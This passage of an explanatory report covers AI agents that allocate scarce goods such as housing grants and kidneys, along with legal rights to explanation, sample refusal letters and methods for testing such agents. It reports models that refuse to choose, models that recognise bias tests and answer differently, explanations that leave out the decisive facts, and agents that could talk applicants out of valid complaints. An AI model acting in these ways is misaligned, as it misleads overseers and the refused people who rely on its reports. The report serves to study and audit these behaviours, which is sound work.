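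This right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means. It may still apply when a council official approves every refusal, if the official always follows the agent's score. In 2023 the same court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever uses the score draws strongly on it.

The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that a human makes using AI. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities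 use to decide who gets essential benefits, so it would probably include a housing agent.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law then postponed most duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, does not list Article 86 among the changes, so the right is formally in force. However, the postponed rules include those on which systems count as high-risk, since Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed part as sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. A council could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply. Until a court settles the point, a refused applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR.

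The United States has no general right of this kind, but its credit law has required reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, doesn't allow a lender to say only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, told lenders that these requirements also apply when they use algorithms too complex for them to explain. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew that guidance.

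These rules wouldn't cover an American city's housing grants, because a grant isn't a loan, but they would still be a good standard for the city's refusal letters.

### A letter to someone below the cut

Suppose the tie band runs from 52 to 68 points, and Mr Ellis has 41. The council writes to him before the draw, while he can still correct his file.

| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| We are sorry to tell you that you have not been awarded a housing grant. | He shouldn't have to read three paragraphs to find the result. |
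| We had 40 grants for 100 eligible applicants, so we gave priority to those in greatest need. | It gives the criterion and makes clear that he was eligible. |
| An AI system collected the facts on the enclosed form from your file, and Anna Reid, a housing officer, checked them. | He learns what the AI did and who is answerable for the check. The council can write this only if she really did it. |
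| Our published table gives you 41 points: 18 for overcrowding, 15 for damp and 8 for high rent. | These are the reasons that produced his score. |
| Applicants needed at least 52 points to enter the draw for the last 15 grants, and at least 69 to get a grant without it. | He can see how far he was from each line without learning anything about other families. |
| You received no points for risk of losing your home, because we found no eviction notice in your file. | This is the likeliest place for a serious mistake. |
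| If you had received a notice by 1 March, please send it by 30 April, as it would add 20 points and put you in the draw. | With 61 points he would be in the band. The cut-off date makes this a way to correct the file, not advice to get evicted. |
| You can also correct anything else on the form, or ask a different officer to review your case, by calling the number below. | He may know about a mistake that the council hasn't thought of. |
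| Whatever you decide, we can send an inspector about the damp. | He still lives in the flat. |

A bad version would read: "We carefully assessed your application under the applicable criteria. Demand was exceptionally high, and on this occasion you were unsuccessful." The first sentence is the empty reason from the Bonn study. The second explains why somebody had to lose, but not why it was Mr Ellis. He would not learn that an eviction notice was missing.

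### A letter to someone who lost the draw

Ms Ortega has 60 points. She needs a different explanation, because the council has no evidence that the winners needed a grant more than she did.

| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| We are sorry to tell you that you did not win a grant in the draw on 9 May. | She learns the result and that chance decided it. |
| You have 60 points, and our scoring cannot reliably show who has the greater need among families with 52 to 68. | The council admits the limits of its measure, which are the reason for the draw. |
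| We had 15 grants for the 45 families in that range, so each had a one in three chance. | She can check the arithmetic and see that her claim counted. |
| We did not find that the winners needed a grant more than you. | Without this, she may conclude that she described her situation badly. |
| Your code was H27, and we published the full list of codes before the draw. | Nobody could have added a friend afterwards. |
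| You can repeat the draw on our website using that night's national lottery numbers, or ask the tenants' association, which has done so. | She doesn't have to trust the council or do the calculation herself. |
| Please check the enclosed form and tell us about any mistake by 30 May, because it may have put you in the wrong group. | A fair draw doesn't help someone who should never have been in it. |
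| If you need help with rent now, Anna Reid can arrange an emergency payment this week. | The offer is specific, and it doesn't depend on her accepting the result. |

The most tempting bad version of the letter is warmer: "Our AI system considered your family's circumstances with great care. Although your need is real, other families needed this support slightly more. We admire your strength, and we hope you will understand that appeals take time away from families in crisis." The claim about other families is false, since they were chosen by random draw. The compliment has nothing to do with the decision, and the last sentence is meant to make her feel guilty about appealing. Some readers would probably still prefer this letter, so the council shouldn't choose its wording by which version gets the fewest complaints.

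If Ms Ortega asks the city's chat assistant why she lost, the agent should answer from the same form and the published draw. It can put the answer in simpler words or in Spanish. If she asks something the record doesn't cover, such as why the table gives 15 points for damp and not 25, the agent should pass the question to an official instead of making up a reason.

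## How current language models allocate scarce goods

A published points table makes most of an agent's decisions for it. If the council instead gave an agent the 100 files and asked it to pick the 40 most deserving families, the underlying language model would have to use its own standard for who deserves a grant. Researchers have studied how models make such choices, mostly by asking them which invented patients should get a kidney. Models often choose differently from the public, and a small change in the task can change their choice.

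### Patients who damaged their own health

Hosseini and colleagues gave 12 models the kidney cases that Chan and colleagues had put to the public. In these cases, one patient had a harmful habit such as smoking and the other did not. Seven of the models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration answered as ten separate participants.

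Models and people held the patient almost equally responsible for the habit itself, rating his responsibility at 4.43 and 4.42 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5. Reasoning models also matched people on his responsibility for the resulting illness, while the other models rated him slightly less responsible.

In a second set of cases, models had to decide who should get the kidney after a doctor had said that both patients had the same prospects. About two-thirds of people had chosen the patient without the habit. Reasoning models chose that patient 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%. Overall, models opted for random selection in 82.6% of trials. They rated the statement that deciding by the habit would be unfair at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

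Hosseini and colleagues call this a judgment-consequence gap, because models rate the patient as responsible but this doesn't affect who they choose to get the kidney. The gap explains only part of the disagreement between models and people. In this second set, models also rated the patient less responsible for his illness than people did (3.9 versus 5.2 out of 7).

Much of that difference comes from patients who could not easily have known the risk. Models rated the patient's responsibility for his illness at 5.1 when he had known the risk and 2.1 when he had no easy way to find out, while people's ratings barely changed. If another person or an AI agent had told the patient that the habit was safe, models treated him much like someone with no information. The models' ratings seem more reasonable here, since it is hard to blame people for a risk that nobody told them about.

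Hosseini and colleagues think the models hold a stable view about fairness. In written reasoning from five configurations, they found 279 answers in which the model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of these, the model acknowledged his responsibility and then appealed to fairness. But a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, and two of the five configurations supplied only an explanation written for the reader. Training against answers that look discriminatory could produce the same words. The researchers reply that random choices rose from 81.5% to 88% with the reasoning mode on, although two models account for most of that increase.

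Random choices also fell, from 83% to 64%, when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. Calling the option "flip a coin" made little difference to the models, unlike the Dutch students who disliked coin tosses. But when the researchers replaced it with "decline to choose", models still chose that option 59% of the time. Some of the apparent support for a lottery may therefore be reluctance to choose at all, which would not help a hospital that has to give the kidney to someone.

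A few models behaved very differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the habit. Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning off, chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer case involving smoking, but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. The hip cases included a surgeon's warning that smoking raises the risk of infection and poor wound healing, so the model may have been responding to that risk rather than blaming the smoker. A hospital that switched to another supplier's model could change former smokers' chances of treatment even if its policy stayed the same.

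### Older models that seldom tossed a coin

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had found nearly the opposite in nine older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, in how much they drank before diagnosis or in how many relatives depended on them. People who were offered a coin toss chose it for nearly every pair. The models hardly ever chose it, or the options the researchers tried in its place, such as "both patients deserve the kidney".

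Models also gave more uniform answers than people did. About 17% of people's answers differed from the most common choice for the pair, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of a model's answers when it faced the same pairs 60 times. A family should get the same score whenever the agent reads its file, so uniformity isn't a fault in itself, but it misleads officials who take a model's unvarying answer as a sign that the case is easy.

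Another experiment combined age, drinking and general health. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People usually favoured the young too, but might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. In effect, the models considered a second factor only when patients were equal on the first. A housing agent that ranked families this way, first by number of children and then by damp, would ignore the damp unless two families had the same number of children.

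Where more than 90% of people agreed, the models agreed with them. In cases that other researchers had designed to divide opinion, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, and less weight to waiting time. Hours of work measure usefulness, which Persad and colleagues would count only in special cases.

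Three of the four people who wrote this paper also wrote the later one, and they think the two sets of results are consistent. The patients in the earlier study differed in ways that people commonly treat as relevant, such as age and health, so models had a basis for choosing. In the later study, the only difference was a past habit whose medical effects the researchers had removed, and models would not use it to choose.

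This is plausible, but some of the 14 earlier pairs differed only in drinking, and the older models still favoured the lighter drinker. The prompts didn't specify that the two patients' prospects were equal, so the models may have treated lighter drinking as a sign that the transplant would go better. Or developers may have trained the newer models differently. Only one model, Llama 3.3, appears in both studies, so the results can't separate these explanations. Testing the newer models on the earlier pairs would help to do so.

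Dickerson and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples. They had decisions from 132 people who each judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained four open models on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the other ten. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58% of people's choices before the training and 77% after it. When people could also choose to toss a coin, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. A decision tree, a simpler program that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, did about equally well after learning from the same data, because a language model has little advantage when each patient is described by three numbers.

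None of these models tossed a coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice. In more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had tossed a coin, the models did not. A housing agent with this fault would use a lottery for some clear cases and decide most close ones itself.

### Dividing several goods

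Other researchers ask models to share out a collection of items among people who value them differently. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, give an example with two people and three items. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Several divisions have some claim to be fair:

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
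|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | The highest total |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The most for whoever does worse |
| Item 3 | Item 1 (nobody gets item 2) | 35 and 35 | Equal value |

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. The first division is not envy-free, because the second person values items 1 and 3 at 60 and her own item at 40.

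Hosseini and Khanna gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten allocation problems that people had solved in an earlier experiment. People often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did unless it was also envy-free. Without instructions to be fair, the models maximised the total value to recipients. However, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the equal division when they could choose from a list. The models may therefore have missed some equal divisions because they had trouble calculating them, not because they gave equality little weight.

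In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to allocate items "fairly" in larger problems, typically with five people and 15 items. They judged the results by a weaker version of the envy test, which allows one person to envy another if removing a single item from the other's share would end the envy.

On average, the three models achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value but scored only 17% to 36% on the envy test. A score of 36% means that someone valued their own share at about a third of another person's, even after one item was removed from the other person's share. An ordinary algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values always passed the test and achieved 86% of the highest total. It does well because the product is small when anyone's value is close to zero.

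The researchers then defined the envy test and told the models to satisfy it. This helped, but the models still did worse as the conflict between equality and total value grew. In a third version, they set the task as a mathematical problem with no mention of fairness or goods. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then performed steadily as the conflict grew, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued to favour total value. An agent asked to "be fair" may therefore apply its own idea of fairness, so the council would do better to state its rule.

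These results may not carry over to housing grants. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which is a severe handicap in a problem with 15 items. They were also more likely to give each person one item when there were as many items as people. The city has fewer grants than families and no family can get two, so its agent could not give several grants to a favoured family, as these models did with items.

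*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in a simulation where a model hands out tasks to recipients who produce different returns from them. Giving most of the tasks to the best performers raises the total return but leaves the others with little, and most models favoured the total return. Common persuasion techniques also changed their allocations easily. This is a more serious problem for the city, because every application letter is an attempt to persuade.

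The benchmark scores a model by multiplying its fairness by its efficiency, according to an earlier version of the paper (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek-V3 came first, although it ranked only 25th on a popular leaderboard for general conversation. Multiplying the scores favours models that balance the two. In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 0.9 for efficiency and 0.3 for fairness gets 0.27, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30. Someone who cares most about efficiency could reasonably prefer the first. The ranking reflects the balance the researchers chose, so a city with a different criterion would need a different ranking.

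### Bias that depends on the task and the measure

*Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used records from the American transplant system to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. For each of 20 kidneys, each model received a list of 15 candidates whose blood type, height and weight suited the donor. In one task the model chose one candidate, and in another it ranked all 15. The models also did both tasks with those three medical facts hidden.

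When the facts about the candidates were hidden, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than women's share of the list, and Gemini chose men more often than theirs. When the facts were shown, all three models chose men and women in closer proportion to their shares, even though every candidate was suitable and the facts gave little reason to prefer one to another.

Hiding the medical facts made Gemini less likely to choose a Black candidate as its single best match, but it put more Black candidates near the top of the full rankings. A hospital that ran only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

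The comparison between groups also depends on how the rankings are scored. Murray and colleagues used the Borda count, a method from elections that here gives 14 points for first place, 13 for second and so on down to none for last. Suppose two candidates from one group come first and last, and two from another group come seventh and ninth. Both groups average seven points, but a candidate from the first group gets the kidney. The count is useful for a waiting list, where second place may bring the next offer. For the housing grants, the council should compare how many people in each group end up above the cut, in the tie band and below it.

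The same study gives a reason to leave simple rules to ordinary programs. The models had to say whether a kidney and a candidate were compatible, meaning that donor and candidate were close enough in height and weight and had compatible blood types. A few lines of code would have found every compatible pair, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even when given the rules, found only half of them, and GPT-4o found 88%.

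### Models that these studies leave out

Hosseini and colleagues tested the newest models in this research, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, all from April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, listed under July in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), and all later models came out too late to be included.

The studies of fair division and organ ranking are further out of date because they used models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Newer models would probably make far fewer arithmetic mistakes. It is harder to predict whether they would also give less weight to total value, because greater ability doesn't determine which division a model should prefer.

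### What developers tell their models about other people

The documents AI companies publish about how their models should behave mostly concern the people who give the instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. A mother whose file the housing agent reads is none of these. If she later asks the city's chat assistant about the refusal, she becomes a user, which gives her more standing with that assistant than she had with the agent that helped make the decision.

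OpenAI gives her some indirect protection. Since September 2025, according to its release notes, OpenAI has expected agents to stay within an agreed scope and avoid or disclose irreversible side effects. But the side-effect rule doesn't cover refusing her, because choosing whom to refuse is the task itself. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) also warns against sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person. Under a fairness rule, the model should treat similar cases consistently and not discriminate by protected traits such as religion.

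Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses "principals" for those whose instructions its model, Claude, should follow: Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and users. Claude should also treat other people decently, and the constitution's standards for professional conduct include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. The ban on deception would rule out telling Ms Ortega that other families needed a grant more when a random draw had decided. The ban on harm is less useful to her, because any choice among the 45 families in the band leaves 30 without a grant, so the agent can't use the ban to decide which ones to refuse.

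None of these principles specifies whether need should count for more than expected benefit, or gives a refused person a right to reasons or an appeal. OpenAI's summaries of its four updates between September 2025 and August 2026 don't mention refused people either. These omissions are partly sensible, because a software company shouldn't choose a city's housing criterion. But a duty to hear objections could apply under any criterion, and a developer could at least have its agents warn an operator that has no appeals process.

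People who are refused may also struggle to learn what is in the documents. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a law professor, objects that the document deals with matters that affect people directly, and argues that Anthropic should have produced a version they could use. Even with a clear version, a family would not know how an agent had treated its file, since Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the text.

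### Whose judgment a model should follow

Suppose two applicants are equally in need, but one lost his flat because he gambled away the rent and the other lost hers in a fire. Many residents might put the gambler second, while the models in the kidney study would probably treat the two alike. The council could train its agent to match residents' judgment, let it follow the ethics of a profession, or have it apply the council's own published rule.

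A model still follows some set of values even if nobody has matched it to public opinion. Dickerson and colleagues warn that these values may come from accidents of training or a developer's assumptions, with no input from the people affected. Residents pay for the grants and live with the results. The researchers' fine-tuning experiment suggests that a few thousand answers can bring a model much closer to public opinion.

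However, the participants in such experiments are mostly Western and educated, and a majority can support a criterion that nobody should use. It is also unclear how a model should match a public that disagrees. If 70% of residents would put the gambler second, a model that always follows the majority will put him second every time. Dickerson and colleagues think a model should also reflect the spread of opinion. That makes sense for a model that advises officials, who ought to know that 30% of residents disagree. It would be odd for a model that makes the decision itself, because the gambler would come second in 70% of runs, and his chances would depend on how many strangers disapproved of him rather than on the strength of his claim.

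Professional ethics offers more protection from prejudice. Medical ethicists have argued about these criteria for decades and can explain why churchgoing should not affect who gets dialysis. Hosseini and colleagues link the models' leniency towards uninformed patients to the weight medical ethics gives to informed choice. But professionals disagree too, and medical ethics offers little guidance on cases involving gamblers and rent.

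A model that follows such an ethic without being asked can also mislead the person using it. Hosseini and colleagues imagine a doctor who reads model output agreeing that a patient caused his own illness. The doctor expects this to affect the recommendation, but it doesn't. A doctor who reads only the recommendation may never notice that the model applied a different ethic from their own.

The gambler can read a published rule before he applies, check whether the agent followed it, and vote against the councillors who wrote it. He can't do any of these things with a preference that a model picked up in training.

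A published rule may be bad. An agent that applied whatever its operator published would exclude psychiatric patients as readily as it counted children. The American officials who used ChatGPT to label humanities grants also had a criterion, and a court found the result unconstitutional. An agent should therefore refuse to apply a rule that is unlawful or plainly discriminatory. If a rule is merely unwise, the agent should tell an official and then apply it. If it quietly corrected the rule instead, applicants would face an unpublished criterion that they could not challenge.

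This argument is weaker for a private landlord, whose tenants can't vote the landlord out, though publishing the rule would still help them.

The published rule seems the best guide for the city, as long as the council considers public opinion and professional ethics when writing it. But no rule will cover every case, and models tend to fill the gaps with their own preferences. If the rule doesn't specify whether gambling away the rent should count, the agent should ask before scoring any files, because otherwise a gambler's place on the list may depend on which model the council bought.

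## Testing whether refused people accept a decision, and for good reason

Before any family applies, the council can use invented files to test how its agent treats a gambler or a badly written file. Testing whether refused people accept the agent's decisions requires people who have really lost something. The council also needs to test whether they would accept a bad decision just as readily, which requires a deliberately flawed procedure. It should run the tests in this order, because an agent that fails on invented files shouldn't handle real ones.

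### Testing the agent without people

Nobody knows the correct score for a family, so the council can't just count the agent's mistakes. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tackles the same problem in software that screens job applicants. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) applies that paper's approach to 14 invented CVs. Removing required qualifications or adding desirable ones produced 210 versions, with a known order of merit within each set. A council can edit housing files in the same way.

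Testing should start with details that ought not to count, such as names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put names suggesting different races and genders on otherwise identical files. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no difference between groups in any of the three areas.

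A result like that means little unless the test could have found a bias. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases of known size in some of the patient rankings. Their test measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell a gap of 0.10 from none. They also asked the models what the requests were for. When only the names differed, the models identified the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they always ranked the candidates equal. When the files also differed in quality, the models volunteered that answer only 2% of the time. The council should therefore vary several facts at once, so that a test file looks like any other.

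An average can also hide what happens to one person. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which the constitution protects. But one model gave the same weakened CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and scores that vary between readings will produce some large gaps by chance. The council can check whether chance explains a gap between two names by comparing it with the gap between two readings of an unchanged file.

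The order of the files can matter more than the names. When Roy and colleagues asked four open models to compare two CVs, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite in rankings of four candidates, where the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place. So the council has to test the model it bought. Having the agent read each family's file separately avoids order effects between families, but the council should still check whether putting the caseworker's note before the payslips changes the result.

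Repeating a run shows how consistent an agent's decisions are. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), the same models ranked homeless households quite differently from one run to the next, and their rankings had almost nothing in common with the official scores. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues looked for another kind of inconsistency in three small open models, using records of homeless households in St. Louis and of emergency patients. A model that compares households two at a time may put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, so that no ranking fits its answers. Coin tosses would produce such circles in a quarter of all trios, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circles.

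The 45 families in the tie band form 14,190 trios, of which at most 3,795 can be circles. If the agent produced 380 circles, its coefficient of consistency would be 1 − 380 ÷ 3,795, or about 0.9, where 1 means no circles. In Pokharel and colleagues' tests, the model with the fewest circles was never the one whose rankings changed least between runs, so a council that compares families in pairs needs to check both circles and changes between runs. An agent that scores files one at a time can't produce circles, so the council only has to count how often a second reading moves a family from clearly above the cut into the band, or from the band to below it. If that happens often, the band is too narrow.

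The last test that doesn't involve people checks the agent's stated reason. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) calls a decision-maker "self-faithful" if changing the fact it names as decisive also changes its decision. According to his letter, Mr Ellis got no points for risk of losing his home because his file contained no eviction notice. If a tester adds a notice to a copy of the file, his score should rise from 41 to 61.

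An ordinary program will add the 20 points correctly, but only if the agent has detected the notice. Models can also fail to detect that something is missing. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from CVs, the models' success rates in detecting the gaps ranged from 26% to 87%, although all of them reliably detected additions. A housing agent with that fault would credit some families with notices they never received.

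If the council lets the agent write its own explanations, it should also look for reasons that the agent leaves out. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, hold that an explanation should mention a fact if, and only if, the fact changed the decision. Suppose a tester changes one fact in each of 100 files and gets these invented results:

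| | Explanation mentions the fact | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The fact changed the decision | 18 | 12 |
| The fact made no difference | 7 | 63 |

The agent kept quiet about 12 of the 30 facts that mattered. The correlation between mattering and being mentioned is

(18 × 63 − 12 × 7) ÷ √(30 × 70 × 25 × 75) ≈ 0.53

where 1 would be perfect. An agent can't improve this figure by mentioning everything, because its mentions would then tell nobody which facts had mattered. Cheah and colleagues trained two small models on this standard and raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.66, so a supplier with a poor result has something to try.

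### An experiment in which people really lose

An agent can pass all these tests and still leave families feeling cheated. People rate the same procedure lower when it goes against them, so asking members of the public, who have lost nothing, to imagine a refusal won't show whether refused families accept the decision.

Onlookers also know only what the researcher tells them. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about imaginary cancer software that was more accurate for one race than for another. Participants found the gap more acceptable when they attributed it to real differences between the groups than when they attributed it to unbalanced data. A council that gives a reassuring explanation can therefore expect onlookers to be more accepting. But the mother who was refused knows that her wages stopped in March, and can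 check the council's account against that.

The council can run some experiments with real grants. If it hasn't decided whether to settle close cases by score or by a draw, it could randomly split the 100 applicants into two pools of 50, with 20 grants per pool, and try one method in each. Everyone then has the same chance of facing either method. Within a pool, it can vary which true reasons a letter gives, whether an official or the agent phones, and whether the appeal form arrives blank or filled in with the facts on file, but everyone should keep the right to appeal.

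Experiments that compare criteria, or compare having an appeal with having none, need to allocate something less important than housing. The council could offer $50 shop vouchers, and residents would apply by describing their household and its needs. Being refused a voucher is much less serious than being refused a home, but it is still a real loss, and researchers can vary the criterion, the decider, the reasons and the appeal without leaving a family homeless.

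Researchers should analyse refused people separately, since the winners' satisfaction would obscure how refused people respond. When two groups face different criteria, their refused members are hard to compare because each criterion refuses different people. Ranking by need might refuse mostly working couples, and ranking by benefit mostly people leaving hospital, who may take any refusal differently. The agent can score everybody under both rules, so researchers can limit the comparison to people whom both rules would refuse. If places are allocated by a draw, researchers can also compare winners with losers. Only chance separates the two groups, so any difference in acceptance beyond chance variation comes from having lost.

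Applicants should rate the procedure before scoring begins and again after they hear the result. The first rating shows what they thought of the procedure when they could still win, and the change in refused applicants' ratings shows how much the loss affected their opinion.

Researchers should also record what people do. In *Improving Applicants' Reactions to Rejection Letters*, rejected job applicants who learned that outside conditions had led to a hiring freeze were more than twice as likely to reapply as those who got a standard letter. In *Closing the Gender Gap in Re-Applications for Senior Roles*, Bohnet, Chai and colleagues sent different messages to 1,386 rejected finalists and found that confidence-boosting information closed the gap between women's and men's rates of reapplying. Cairo's registered trial, *Staying in the game* (2025), will record whether people turned down by the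 Lundbeck Foundation, a science funder, intend to reapply and whether they do.

What refused people do next is better evidence of acceptance than how they rate the decision, but an untrue reason can change their behaviour too. Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021), in *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence*, studied candidates whom a staffing company had rejected. Women were less likely than men to apply again, but telling candidates that they had been rejected for "fit" rather than "quality" almost removed the difference. Candidates received one of these reasons at random, so the wording probably worked on many people who had been rejected for a different reason.

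Applying again does not mean approval either. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) describes a German research scheme that drew lots before any expert review. The scheme attracted more interest in its second year, but its applicants were almost evenly split, with 49.6% preferring the lottery and 47.8% the conventional method.

A bare count of appeals can mislead the council even more. Suppose 10 of the 60 refused families have an error in their files, and the council tries two letters:

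| Families who appeal | Plain letter | Warm letter |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 10 with an error | 6 | 2 |
| Of the 50 without one | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 6 |

The warm letter cuts appeals by more than half and leaves eight errors uncorrected instead of four. The council would have to reread the files of families who didn't appeal to detect this with real grants. In the voucher experiment, the researchers can plant the errors themselves, so they know from the start who should complain.

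### How many refused people it takes

Suppose the council wants to know whether one letter makes refused people more willing to accept the decision than another. A realistic improvement might be 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, that is 0.3 points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists, which they call 80% power, and no more than a 5% risk of a false positive if it doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is then

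2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Two groups need 784 refused people. The city refuses 60 a round, so it needs 14 rounds, which would take seven years at two rounds a year, even if everybody answered.

With a single round and 30 people in each group, the council could reliably detect only a difference of at least √(2 × 7.84 ÷ 30), or about 0.7 standard deviations. That is more than a point on the seven-point scale, and few changes to a letter will have an effect that large.

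Using the ratings from before the decision can shorten the wait, because they account for some of the variation between people. If the earlier and later ratings correlate at 0.6, the number of people needed falls by 36%, to about 251 in each group, and the experiment takes nine rounds. Seven cities of the same size could also run the original experiment together and finish in two rounds.

The voucher experiment is faster still. If 40% of applicants win, as in the housing scheme, 1,307 applicants would produce the 784 refusals. The 523 vouchers would cost about $26,000. Researchers can test the decider, the reasons and the appeal on the same people, provided they vary each one independently. Testing whether two changes work better together takes about four times as many people for a difference of the same size.

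### Claiming that a change makes no difference

A council that finds no significant difference after one round can't conclude that people accept the agent's refusals as readily as an official's. If the two groups of 30 differed by 0.02 standard deviations, the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 0.4 in either direction.

An equivalence test deals with this. The researchers decide beforehand the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, say 0.2 in either direction, and then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, they can conclude that any real difference is too small to matter. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. With 392 people in each group, the same difference of 0.02 has an interval from about −0.10 to 0.14, which passes.

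Showing that two letters differ by less than a set limit takes slightly more people than detecting a difference of that size. For an 80% chance of passing the test when the letters are equally good, the council needs about 428 people in each group, or 15 rounds. If it narrows the limit to 0.1, it needs about 1,710 people in each group, or 58 rounds.

The choice of limit can decide the result. Wang and colleagues tested whether job seekers valued procedures more as a system made more mistakes. The change in how much they valued an appeal stayed within a limit of 3 percentage points. The change for human involvement failed the test at the chosen limit of 5 points but would have passed at 7. The council should therefore agree the limit with a tenants' group before it collects answers, because officials who set it afterwards can pick one that lets the result pass.

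### A flawed procedure with a polished explanation

A high rating could mean that the procedure is good or that the agent is persuasive. To tell these apart, researchers have to give some people a procedure they ought to reject.

In the voucher experiment, they could have the system discard everything that half the applicants wrote on the second page of the form. The agent would write to all refused applicants equally well, thanking them for the detail they had given. Half of the people under each procedure would get only the letter. The other half could also open the record behind their score, where anyone whose second page had disappeared would find the boxes empty. These are invented averages for the four groups' acceptance, from 1 to 7:

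| | Letter only | Letter and record |
|---|---|---|
| Sound procedure | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Flawed procedure | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In these results, people who see only the letter miss the flaw, but people who can inspect the record notice it and object. If the last figure were 4.5 instead, people would be accepting the bad procedure about as readily as the good one, even with the evidence in front of them. The agent would then be producing perceived legitimacy without deserved legitimacy. The test includes groups with the sound procedure because being able to inspect a record might itself raise or lower acceptance.

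The researchers need about 126 refused people in each of the four groups to detect an extra fall in acceptance of 0.5 standard deviations under the flawed procedure. To claim that acceptance did not fall, they need an equivalence test, which requires about 137 people in each group for a limit of 0.5 standard deviations.

The researchers should also log who opened the record and ask people whether they saw anything wrong. Afterwards, they must tell everyone about the flaw, and can then ask again whether people accept the decision. If acceptance drops sharply only after this debriefing, people cared about the flaw but the record didn't help them find it, and the council needs a clearer one. If acceptance stays high, people may not mind losing a page of answers, and the researchers need to repeat the test with a flaw that matters more.

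Another group could open the record and then talk to the agent. Some of them will start the conversation with a justified objection. If they end it satisfied even though nobody has corrected their score, the agent is talking people out of complaints they should make.

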